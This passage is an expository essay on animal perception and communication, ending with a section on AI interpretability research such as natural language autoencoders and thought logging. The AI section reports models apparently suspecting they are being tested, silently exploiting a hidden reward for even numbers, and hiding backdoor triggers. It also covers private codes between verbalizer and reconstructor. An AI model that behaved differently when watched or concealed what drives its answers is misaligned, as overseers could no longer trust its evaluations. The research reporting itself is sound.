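where d(A, B) is the distance between experiences A and B. This means that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. The table shows how distances alone can reveal the number of dimensions.

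| Distances between experiences | Simplest space that fits |
|---|---|
| A to B is 1, B to C is 1, A to C is 2 | A line |
| A, B and C are all 1 apart | A flat surface, where they form a triangle |
| A, B, C and D are all 1 apart | Three-dimensional space, where they form a pyramid |

A person could work out from an animal's confusions how similar colours look to it, without having had any of the experiences. But confusions only measure small differences. If an animal never confuses red with either green or blue, its mistakes do not show which one looks more like red to it. Researchers can try to compare these larger differences by counting the smallest noticeable steps between the colours, or by testing how readily the animal treats a new colour like one it has learned, but the two methods may give different answers.

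### Hummingbirds and colours outside the rainbow

People have three types of cone, the cells in the eye that make colour vision possible. Purple light stimulates the blue- and red-sensitive cones but has little effect on the green-sensitive ones. No single wavelength does this, so the rainbow contains no purple, and scientists call purple a nonspectral colour. Birds have a fourth type of cone, sensitive to ultraviolet light, so they might see several more nonspectral colours, such as ultraviolet mixed with red or with green.

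In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) tested this on wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado over three summers. They built two tubes that could each display mixtures of ultraviolet, blue, green and red light. They put one next to a saucer of sugar water and the other next to a saucer of plain water, and recorded which one each bird visited first. They swapped the two between trials so that the birds could not rely on remembering where the sugar was.

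The researchers ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits. They used a statistical model to estimate that birds that had learned the task chose the rewarded colour an average of 83% of the time in the experiments with nonspectral colours, and 58% in control experiments where the two lights were identical. The birds could also distinguish two mixtures of ultraviolet and green. Both mixtures stimulated the green-sensitive cones about equally, so the birds were probably comparing signals from their ultraviolet-sensitive and green-sensitive cones.

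Such colours are common in the wild. Stoddard and colleagues estimated that hummingbirds would see about 30% of 965 plumage colours and 35% of 2,350 plant colours as nonspectral. The figures for people were 7% and 19%.

The experiments support a map of hummingbird colours that includes regions missing from the human map, but they do not establish its shape. The birds distinguished mixtures of ultraviolet and green more reliably when a model of their cones placed the colours further apart, but mixtures of ultraviolet and red showed no clear trend. Stoddard and colleagues also say their results do not prove that bird colour vision uses all four types of cone together. Showing that birds need exactly four basic lights to match every colour they can see would be better evidence.

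The experiments also do not show what ultraviolet mixed with green looks like to a hummingbird. It might look like a single new colour, as purple does to people. But a bird that saw two colours at once, much as people hear two notes in a chord, could have passed the same tests.

### Mantis shrimps and their twelve receptor types

Some mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor. Popular writers concluded that these animals must see far richer colours than people do. Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You've Been Told* quotes one who imagined them seeing "a thermonuclear bomb of light and beauty" where people see a rainbow.

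In *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp* (2014), Thoen, How and colleagues tested how well the animals distinguish colours. According to Popular Science, they trained between four and seven mantis shrimps to recognise ten colours, then offered them a choice between a familiar colour and another that differed in wavelength by 5 to 100 nanometres. The animals chose correctly up to 80% of the time when the difference was 50 to 100 nanometres, but did no better than chance when it was less than 25.

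Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod crustaceans*, put the smallest difference in wavelength that mantis shrimps can detect at 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the part of the spectrum. For people it is 1 to 8 nanometres, and for honeybees 5 to 20. Mantis shrimps have more types of colour receptor than either, so having more types does not guarantee finer distinctions.

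Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps recognise colours by scanning a scene with receptors that each detect their own narrow band of colour, without comparing signals from different receptors as people do. In *Study finds mantis shrimp process vision differently than other organisms*, Yirka (2014) explains that this would need little processing in the brain and could make colour recognition very fast.

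Later experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Streets, England and Marshall (2022) found in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* that mantis shrimps could tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. This should be hard if they simply registered which receptors were active, because pale colours and grey both activate many receptors at once.

Wang and Marshall trained mantis shrimps to pick a coloured cable tie over two grey ones, then tested them under coloured light. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Shrimps trained on green were right 76% of the time under green light, and those trained on red were right 74% of the time under red light. Those trained on blue were right 40% of the time under blue light, which was not significantly better than chance, perhaps because the blue and grey ties contrasted too little. Wang and Marshall conclude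 that mantis shrimps both compare signals and sort colours into bands.

They also propose that four rows of the eye make the comparisons separately, each covering a different part of the spectrum. If so, a mantis shrimp's colour experience might be more like a set of short scales than one twelve-dimensional space. But nobody has mapped it, and laboratory tests may underestimate what the animals can do. Streets and colleagues found that mantis shrimps performed worse after being kept under artificial light.

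### A map of smells

Maps can be especially useful for things we have few words for, such as smells. In 2023 Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues published the Principal Odor Map. They trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules and the words experts had used to describe their smells. The network learned to place molecules with similar smells close together.

To test the map, the researchers asked 15 trained people to rate new molecules using 55 words, such as "fruity". For slightly more than half of the molecules, the network's predictions were closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's ratings were.

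The map can distinguish two molecules that people would both call fruity. Someone with no sense of smell could also use it to learn which of two molecules smells more like a third. But the network learned from human descriptions, so the map mainly describes human smell. A map of a dog's smell experiences would need evidence about which odours dogs confuse and which they treat as similar. Even with that map, someone might know where the smell of a bone belongs on it and still have no idea what a bone smells like to a dog.

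### Akins and Dennett on what science leaves out

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thinks Nagel gave up on the bat's point of view too early. In "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" (1993), she examined what neuroscientists had learned about bat sonar. Some bats lower the pitch of their calls as they approach a target, which keeps the echo at the frequency their ears detect best. Parts of their brains respond to specific features of the echo, such as its delay or the changes caused by an insect's fluttering wings.

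Human vision represents a world of solid objects, but Akins argued that a bat's brain might use such signals to control the hunt without representing one. If she is right, even Nagel's cautious description of sonar as a kind of three-dimensional perception may be misleading, and science can correct it.

She also doubted that anyone can say in advance what science must leave out, because she saw no clear division between what an experience represents and how it feels. Nagel can agree that scientists will keep making discoveries about the bat's point of view, since his objective phenomenology depends on them. But he would still ask why these discoveries should eventually lead us to understand what sonar is like.

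Dennett says a description could capture thoughts completely, and he thinks the same about experiences. According to The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer what is it like to be a bat*, he holds that outside observers could discover the most important features of a bat's consciousness. How far this conflicts with Nagel's view depends on which features are important. Nagel could accept that observers can discover the structure of the bat's experience, but not that whatever they can't discover doesn't matter.

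### Lewis on abilities and facts

The American philosopher David Lewis agreed with Nagel that lessons cannot teach people what an unfamiliar experience is like. His example in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) was Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted it could learn all about its chemistry and its effects on the brain and still not know what it tastes like.

But Lewis denied that this person is missing a fact. Developing an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, he argued that knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, mainly to remember it, imagine it and recognise it when it happens again. He thought people gain these abilities by tasting Vegemite, without learning any new fact. Similarly, someone could read a swimming manual that leaves out no facts and still be unable to swim.

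If Lewis is right, a description of a bat's experience could be complete without enabling anyone to imagine the experience. Nagel would then be right that people can't take up the bat's point of view by reading about it, and Dennett could still be right that the description left nothing out.

Critics have argued that people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Earl Conee imagined someone with no visual imagination who sees red for the first time. She seems to know what red is like while she is looking at it, although she can't imagine it. Lewis could answer that she can at least recognise red later. But people see shades so similar to one another that they can't recognise a particular one a minute later, and they still seem to know what each one is like while looking at it.

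Brian Loar objected instead that people can reason with what they learn from experience. Someone who has just tasted Vegemite might think, "If it tastes like this to my sister, she will hate it." Such an argument can contain a thought but not an ability.

These objections suggest that people gain more than abilities, but they might gain a new way of thinking about a fact they could already describe, rather than a new fact. For example, a scientist who already knew which brain state occurs when people taste Vegemite could, after tasting it, come to think of that state as "this taste". If so, a description might state every fact about a bat's experience without expressing any of them in the way the bat could grasp them.

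### Whether two experiences could share one structure

Suppose a creature has four tastes, arranged in a square in its quality space. If every taste moved one corner clockwise, the distances between them would stay the same. Two creatures could therefore have the same quality space even if sugar tasted to one the way salt tasted to the other. Testing which foods they confused would not reveal this difference.

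Such a swap is harder with human colours because their space is lopsided. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging the two would change how close each is to white. This makes some swaps detectable. But even if a space were completely lopsided, a different set of qualities could have the same arrangement.

The biologist Richard Dawkins speculated in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that bats might experience the textures they detect by sonar as something like colours. Finding that these textures had exactly the same structure as human colours would fit his idea, but it would also fit the idea that sonar feels unlike anything people have experienced. Lee accepts that structure alone never fully describes an experience. Bîclea, in *The Difficulties of Developing an Objective Phenomenology*, likewise argues that no structural description can capture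 every felt quality.

Some philosophers would reply that an experience's quality is just its place in the structure. On that view, sonar textures and colours would feel the same if they had the same structure, and a complete map would describe the experience fully. But things that are not experiences can have this structure too. Engineers could build a machine with four light sensors that passed all the hummingbird tests, and its internal states might be arranged in the same way as the bird's colours. Either the machine would then see colours as the bird does, or seeing a colour involves more than the colour's place on the map.

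## Whether decoding animal signals reveals animal thoughts

Hummingbirds and mantis shrimps can't report what they see, so researchers infer it from their choices. But many animals signal to one another, and several teams now use machine learning to look for structure in recordings of their calls. Translating those calls might seem to provide what was missing in the search for a sentence that expresses the dog's thought.

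Translating an animal's signal is not the same as putting the animal's thought into words. Listeners may be able to tell from a woman's accent that she grew up in Glasgow while she is thinking about lunch, and she leaves most of her thoughts about lunch unsaid. Likewise, an animal's signal can carry information that the animal is not thinking about, and an animal can have thoughts that none of its signals convey.

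### What a honeybee cannot dance

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch (2019), in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language*, argues that every known animal species represents far more than it can signal. His clearest example is the honeybee. A bee that has found flowers returns to the dark hive and dances, repeatedly running in a straight line while waggling her body. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, so a run 40 degrees to the right of straight up means the flowers are 40 degrees to the right of the sun. A longer run means the flowers are farther away.

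The honeybee's waggle dance is one of the easiest animal signals to translate, but it leaves out much of what the bee knows. A bee can remember for days which colour of flower had nectar, but the dance does not convey colour. Bees can also learn to choose by whether two colours are the same or different and immediately apply the rule to patterns, though they have no signal for "same" or "different".

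Dolphins show a similar gap between what they can understand and what they can signal to each other. Dolphins taught a system of human gestures can distinguish "take the hoop to the ball" from "take the ball to the hoop". In another experiment, one dolphin saw a signal showing which of two paddles to press, but its partner had to press first. When the researchers stopped the two from seeing each other, some pairs still succeeded at first. But these pairs failed completely when the dolphins swapped roles, and had to be retrained from scratch when the researchers changed which paddle went with which signal. The partner had apparently learned to react to incidental sounds, and the first dolphin had no way to call "left".

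Fitch concludes that an animal's lack of a signal for something is no evidence that the animal lacks a concept of it. He counts any nonlinguistic representation of a class of things as a concept. This standard is much looser than Beck's, but Fitch's argument doesn't need a stricter one.

Researchers can sometimes learn about a mental state that an animal doesn't naturally signal by teaching it a new signal. Rhesus monkeys learned to press a button for a small, certain reward when a question about colours was too hard, and they immediately used it correctly for questions about area. Researchers often interpret a press as "I don't know". Fitch takes such results to show, contrary to Davidson, that monkeys have beliefs about their own beliefs. The "I don't know" interpretation may be too strong, since a monkey could press the button because a choice feels difficult, without having any concept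 of knowledge.

### "There is a leopard" or "climb a tree"

The same problem arises with natural signals. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of these calls when no predator was present. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into the trees at the leopard call, look up or run into the bushes at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call.

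The leopard call could mean "leopard", "there is a leopard" or "climb a tree". All three fit what the listeners do, but they are different kinds of meaning. The first is a word that neither claims nor commands anything, the second is a statement that can be false, and the third is an order, which can be ignored but can't be false.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that some signals can both report a fact and direct a response. She called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. On her account, a signal's content depends on what it is for. The leopard call exists because it gets monkeys into trees, which normally helps them only when a leopard is near, so the call both reports the leopard and directs the climb. A shout of "Leopard!" comes closer to the call's meaning than "There is a leopard, so climb a tree", which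 has two parts joined by an inference. People who hear "Fire!" similarly learn what is happening and what to do in one step.

An experiment with Diana monkeys, another African species, counts against reading such calls purely as orders. In 1999 Klaus Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth played females a male's alarm call and, five minutes later, the sound of a predator. The females gave few alarm calls of their own at a leopard's growl if the male's call had been for a leopard, and many more if it had been for an eagle. They seem to have learned from the male's call which predator was there. But the result fits Millikan's double signal as well as it fits a plain statement.

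If Millikan is right, the content of a vervet's alarm call depends partly on the call's history, and we can infer little from it about the caller's mind. Like Dennett's cuckoo chick, a vervet might act without knowing why. It might warn others of a leopard while representing only something large and frightening in the grass.

In Dorit Bar-On's view, an alarm call shows the caller's fear, much as a growl shows anger. Fear is directed at something, so listeners can tell from the call that something frightening is nearby. They can often also tell what the caller is about to do. None of this requires the caller to intend to inform anyone, or the listeners to work out what the caller believes. Similarly, someone who hears a friend yelp and sees her drop a pan learns that the pan is hot, although the yelp did not state this. If alarm calls work in the same way, they are good evidence of an animal's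 state of mind, but it is a mistake to look for a sentence that translates them.

### A map of bonobo calls

For *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, the largest recent attempt to establish what a species' calls mean, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) studied wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo without first choosing a sentence to express what each call means. Berthet explains in ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech* that she recorded more than 300 details of each call's context, such as whether another group was nearby and whether the caller was feeding or resting. She also noted what the caller and its audience started, continued and stopped doing over the next two minutes.

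The team used these records to place the calls on a map, where calls used in similar contexts lie close together. The position of a call type is the average position of all its recorded uses. If bonobos usually set off after one call and usually settle down after another, the two calls will be far apart. The map describes how bonobos use a call but does not translate it.

The researchers then looked for compositionality, which means that the meaning of a combination depends on its parts and how they combine. To qualify, the parts had to differ in meaning, and the combination's meaning had to differ from that of each part but derive from both. Four combinations met these criteria, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer". Here "bad" describes the person's dancing, so a bad dancer who is also a doctor may be an excellent doctor, whereas a blond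 dancer who is also a doctor is a blond doctor.

Translating positions on the map into English proved harder. Berthet suggests "I would like to..." for the peep call and "let's stay together" for the whistle. She suggests "let's relax" for a peep followed by a whistle, which bonobos use in tense situations. But in Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, she says the team is not yet sure exactly what such combinations mean. The context of a call can also differ from its content, just as people at bus stops often talk about the weather.

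In *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, Klinedinst (2025) points out that Berthet and colleagues found no general rule linking the meanings of parts to the meanings of wholes. English speakers who know "bad dancer" and "mopper" understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it. If each bonobo call combination relates to its parts in a different way, bonobos might learn or inherit each combination's meaning as a unit.

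*Structure without semantics* (Wartel, Lind and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper, statistical criticism. It reanalyses the data, which consist of 735 observations of 30 bonobos. Of these, 170 were pairs of calls, divided among 19 combinations with 5 to 18 examples each. Wartel and colleagues replaced every detail of context with the equivalent of a coin toss, so that no call had any real connection with its context, and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. It still produced at least one significant result in 34.5% of the runs, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps in the original records. Meeting the three criteria for compositionality is harder than producing one significant result, so these percentages are not the chance of finding a compositional call by luck.

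Their other test matters more. They measured how well the call types separate on a corrected version of the map:

R = I_B / I_T

Here I_B is the variation between the average positions of the call types, and I_T is the total variation. R was 0.121, so differences between call types accounted for about 12% of the variation. The researchers then shuffled the calls' labels, again 10,000 times, and about 26% of the shuffles gave an R at least as high. This makes the map weak evidence even for the meanings of single calls, which the claim about combinations depends on. The calls could still have meanings, since hundreds of irrelevant details could hide a few important ones.

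### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. A common one in the eastern Caribbean has two slow clicks followed by three quick ones. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) notes that each clan has its own dialect of codas and that some codas help distinguish individual callers. Like an accent, a coda can reveal a whale's clan even if the whale is not thinking about clans.

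In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Sharma, Gero and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas recorded from at least 60 whales in one clan. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 types, but Sharma and colleagues found that four features account for the variety better.

| Feature | What varies | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The relative spacing of the clicks | 18 |
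| Tempo | The coda's overall length | 5 |
| Ornament | Whether there is an extra click at the end | 2 |
| Rubato | Whether successive codas get longer, get shorter or stay the same | 3 |

If all the options combined freely, there would be 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 codas. A choice among 21 types carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits of information, while a choice among 540 carries up to about 9.1. Whales do not use every combination, but they use at least 143 frequently. These figures measure how much codas could convey, and a large capacity does not show that a system conveys meaning. For example, a four-digit combination lock has 10,000 meaningless settings, or more than 13 bits.

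The whales seem to notice some of these features. When two whales' codas overlapped, their lengths differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for other pairs of codas of the same type. After a whale added an extra click, its partner was more likely to join in, pause or stop calling. Sharma and colleagues say that they studied the structure of the codas and not their meaning.

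*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) describes frequency patterns in the whales' clicks and compares them to the vowels "a" and "i". In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the marine biologist Luke Rendell calls the comparison "completely nonsense". He suspects that the recordings produced the pattern, and sees no evidence that whales respond to it. Stephanie King, another marine biologist, thinks the pattern may reflect how alert the whale is.

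The later findings make a random recording fault less likely, but they do not resolve King's objection. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, report that the two kinds of coda also behave in some ways like vowels. For example, a-codas are generally longer, i-codas come in a short and a long form, and a click at the edge of a coda sometimes matches the neighbouring coda instead of its own, much as people blend adjacent speech sounds. Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, analysed 1,952 codas and found that the last two codas in a sequence predict the next one better than the last one alone.

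There is less evidence about how whales use codas. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) reports a study of nearly 1,400 codas from 15 whales. Near ships, the whales shortened their codas and used more a-codas. Beguš sees a possible "first glimpse of meaning" in this, but the whales might just be coping with the noise. When people raise their voices in a loud factory, listeners can learn something about the machines from the volume, even if nobody is talking about the machines. According to SoylentNews, the phonology study acknowledges that nobody has established what codas mean, and Beguš hopes to understand about 20 whale expressions by 2031.

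### Predicting dolphin sounds

Researchers know more about what some dolphin whistles mean. Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle, and others can copy it, which helps separated animals find each other. In 2025 Laela Sayigh and colleagues reported that wild dolphins in Florida also share more than 20 other types of whistle. In early playback tests, dolphins tended to move away from one of these, so it may be an alarm.

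In the same year, Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins from the Wild Dolphin Project, which the marine biologist Denise Herzing founded. The model turns the recordings into a series of sound units and predicts which unit comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Good predictions would show that the sounds have a regular order, but the model could make them without anyone knowing what the sounds mean.

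The project's divers also play invented whistles that stand for things dolphins like, such as seagrass and scarves, hoping that dolphins will copy a whistle to ask for the object. If this works, people and dolphins will share a few signals that both understand how to use. But like the monkeys' button, these signals would be new, and they would not show what dolphins' existing signals mean.

### What would support a translation

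Observing when animals call can suggest a translation, but a playback experiment can show whether the call itself affects listeners. Researchers could play sperm whales two codas that differ only in their "vowel". If the whales responded differently to the two, Rendell's objection would be much weaker. Sharma and colleagues think playback is necessary for finding out what codas mean, but warn that it could have lasting effects on an already vulnerable population.

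Playback can also test whether animals respond to a call's meaning and not just its sound. Vervets have two different-sounding calls for meeting a rival group. In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played a recording of one monkey giving the first call when no rivals were around, until the other monkeys stopped reacting. The listeners then largely ignored the same monkey's second call. But monkeys that had learned to ignore one caller's leopard call still reacted to that caller's eagle call. The listeners seemed to group the calls by what they were about.

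Researchers can test for a rule of combination by playing animals a combination they have never heard. Japanese tits, a species of songbird, gather to harass a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a recruitment call. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced the recruitment call with that of willow tits, which live alongside Japanese tits, and the birds responded in much the same way. Klinedinst is cautious about this result because European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees, birds they have never met. The Japanese tits might therefore have recognised the new combination by some inherited resemblance. He suggests testing birds that have never lived with willow tits. If they do not respond, experience rather than inherited recognition probably explains the original result.

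One of Suzuki's later experiments gives more direct evidence of what the listener thinks. In 2018 he played tits their alarm call for snakes and moved a stick like a snake. The birds approached the stick, but rarely did so when they heard other calls or when the stick moved differently. The call apparently leads them to look for something snake-like, which suggests that it brings to mind how a snake looks or moves.

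Even so, "Snake!" would only approximate what the tit represents. The tit might represent a snake as a long thing that slithers or as a thing that climbs to nests, and it would approach the stick either way. The experiment also tests the listener, and the caller may be in a different mental state. And it can only reveal representations that the birds have a call for. To find out what a honeybee remembers about a flower's colour, for example, researchers still have to offer her coloured flowers and see which one she lands on.

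## How much of an AI model's internal state can be put into words

Nobody can read a honeybee's memory of a flower directly from her brain, but researchers can record every number in an AI model's activations, change any of them and rerun the model to see what happens. They still lack an account of what the numbers represent, and several groups are now trying to produce one automatically in ordinary sentences.

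### Chalmers's thought logs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system whose states for "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal.

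Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", which would use the facts about how a system works to produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, an 80% confident judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The list could not be complete, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Monday, and so on. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

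Some states don't fit well in a list of sentences. Chalmers therefore extends his proposal to "generalized propositional attitudes", which include states like a mouse's map of its surroundings. Such a map can be right or wrong, and a researcher can specify its content as a spatial structure or as a set of possible situations. He also allows for propositions that no human language can express. A log might need new notation for these, and even then might capture them imperfectly. For perception, he suggests either giving the interpreter the experience of redness or settling for a mathematical specification of it. Such a specification would describe the state without expressing it, so even a very good thought log could contain many entries of this kind.

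Chalmers also considers what would make an entry correct. According to many philosophical theories, a state's content depends on what it carries information about, what the system uses it for, or both. He discusses a network that learned to play Othello. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that tracked whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the pattern to the one for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. The pattern therefore met both criteria, since it carried information about the piece on that square and the network used it to choose moves.

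However, the researchers had to decide in advance to look for black and white pieces. Like Bermúdez's comparison of four sentences about a rat, this kind of test can only confirm a proposition that somebody has already thought of. A thought logger would have to come up with the propositions itself.

### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method that needs no list of candidates. They start with three copies of a language model and leave one, the target, unchanged. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one point in the passage, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The second copy, the verbalizer, takes this activation and writes a text of up to about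 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The third, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from that text alone.

The researchers then compare the reconstruction with the original. They adjust the reconstructor to make its output closer to the original, and reward the verbalizer for texts that led to small errors. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable language.

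This training fails if it starts with an ordinary language model, which has never received an activation in place of a word and responds to one with nonsense. The researchers therefore first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read short passages and guess what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the passages, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained.

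The researchers measure success by the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the mean of all the activations, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their mean is (0.5, 0.5).

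| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

The average error is 0.2 and the average distance from the mean is 0.5, so the share recovered is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

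### What the texts get right and wrong

The training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing the truth, so the researchers tested its texts in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

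The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes to the activation had less effect. This is better evidence that the text captured something the model was using, although the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt.

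The verbalizer's texts can sometimes be checked with another method. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate technique, which traces how internal features affect an answer, supported this account.

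Anthropic is especially interested in whether its models suspect they are being tested, since a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer's texts showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being suspicious. Rewriting tests to look more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any one of 50 texts showed suspicion.

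The texts also contain many false statements. One text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Further training did not make false claims noticeably rarer. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading the texts for repeated themes.

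Nobody knows how often claims about what the model suspects or intends are wrong, because they can't be checked the way a claim about a passage can, by reading the passage.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Pierucci and colleagues describe reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. But a score of 0.7 does not show that words can capture 70% of what is in an activation, or that they cannot capture the other 30%.

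The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code of their own, in which false sentences can carry accurate information. Two people could do the same by agreeing that "the roses are late this year" means that a ship has left port. The listener would learn about the ship even if the roses were on time. In early experiments without the starting summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as the score rose.

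Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so the information does not depend much on the exact wording or order. But it could still depend on false claims. A false claim about a Korean king keeps its meaning when translated into French, and the reconstructor may have learned what sort of passage such claims go with.

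A later experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests that this can happen. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The two reached nearly the same score after the full training.

| Starting summaries | Share of variance recovered | True claims before the main training | True claims after it |
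|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The main training removed material that did not help reconstruction. When the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer soon stopped writing that sentence. But a false statement that varies with the passage can help reconstruction, so the training put little pressure on the verbalizer to drop it.

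Part of the explanation may be that a few true words account for most of the score. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about that word, scored 0.67. The experiment used one small model and little training data, and even its ordinary version was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Still, it shows that texts that are almost entirely false can score about 0.7.

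Reconstructors may also work better on text from their own verbalizer than on text from other sources. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor labels that a different method had written for features inside a model, and the results almost always scored very badly. This could be because the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code, but it could also be because each label described a single feature, whereas the reconstructor had learned to produce whole activations. Lin and Chanin suspect a mistake in their approach.

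An activation can get a low score even if everything in it can be put into words. The text may be too short. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a text of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits. An activation of 5,000 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, takes up 80,000 bits, so a 500-token text could not specify every such activation exactly, even if each number stood for something ordinary. Training may also have stopped too soon, since the score was still rising slowly. And the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower score than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its texts did best on four of five tests of how informative they were.

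Without a limit on length, the verbalizer could write out the numbers in the activation and the reconstructor could copy them to get a perfect score. Like Beck's list of the colours in the *Mona Lisa*, the text would only be instructions for making a copy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that some information might be impossible for a model to verbalize. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it misbehave, which the model might be unable to report even when researchers can detect it by examining the model's internal workings. The researchers could still say what the trigger was, so the limit would be on the model's ability to report it rather than on human language.

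### States a model can report and states it only uses

Another method tries to find the states that a model is in a position to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the "Jacobian lens", which measures how small changes in an activation affect the words a model might produce now or later. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate

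J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and h_final,t′ is the model's final internal state at position t′, which is either t or later. The fraction is the rate at which the final state changes when h_ℓ,t changes slightly. The researchers average this rate over many positions in 1,000 texts. They combine the average with the model's fixed rule for turning its final state into words to get one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "orange" at some point.

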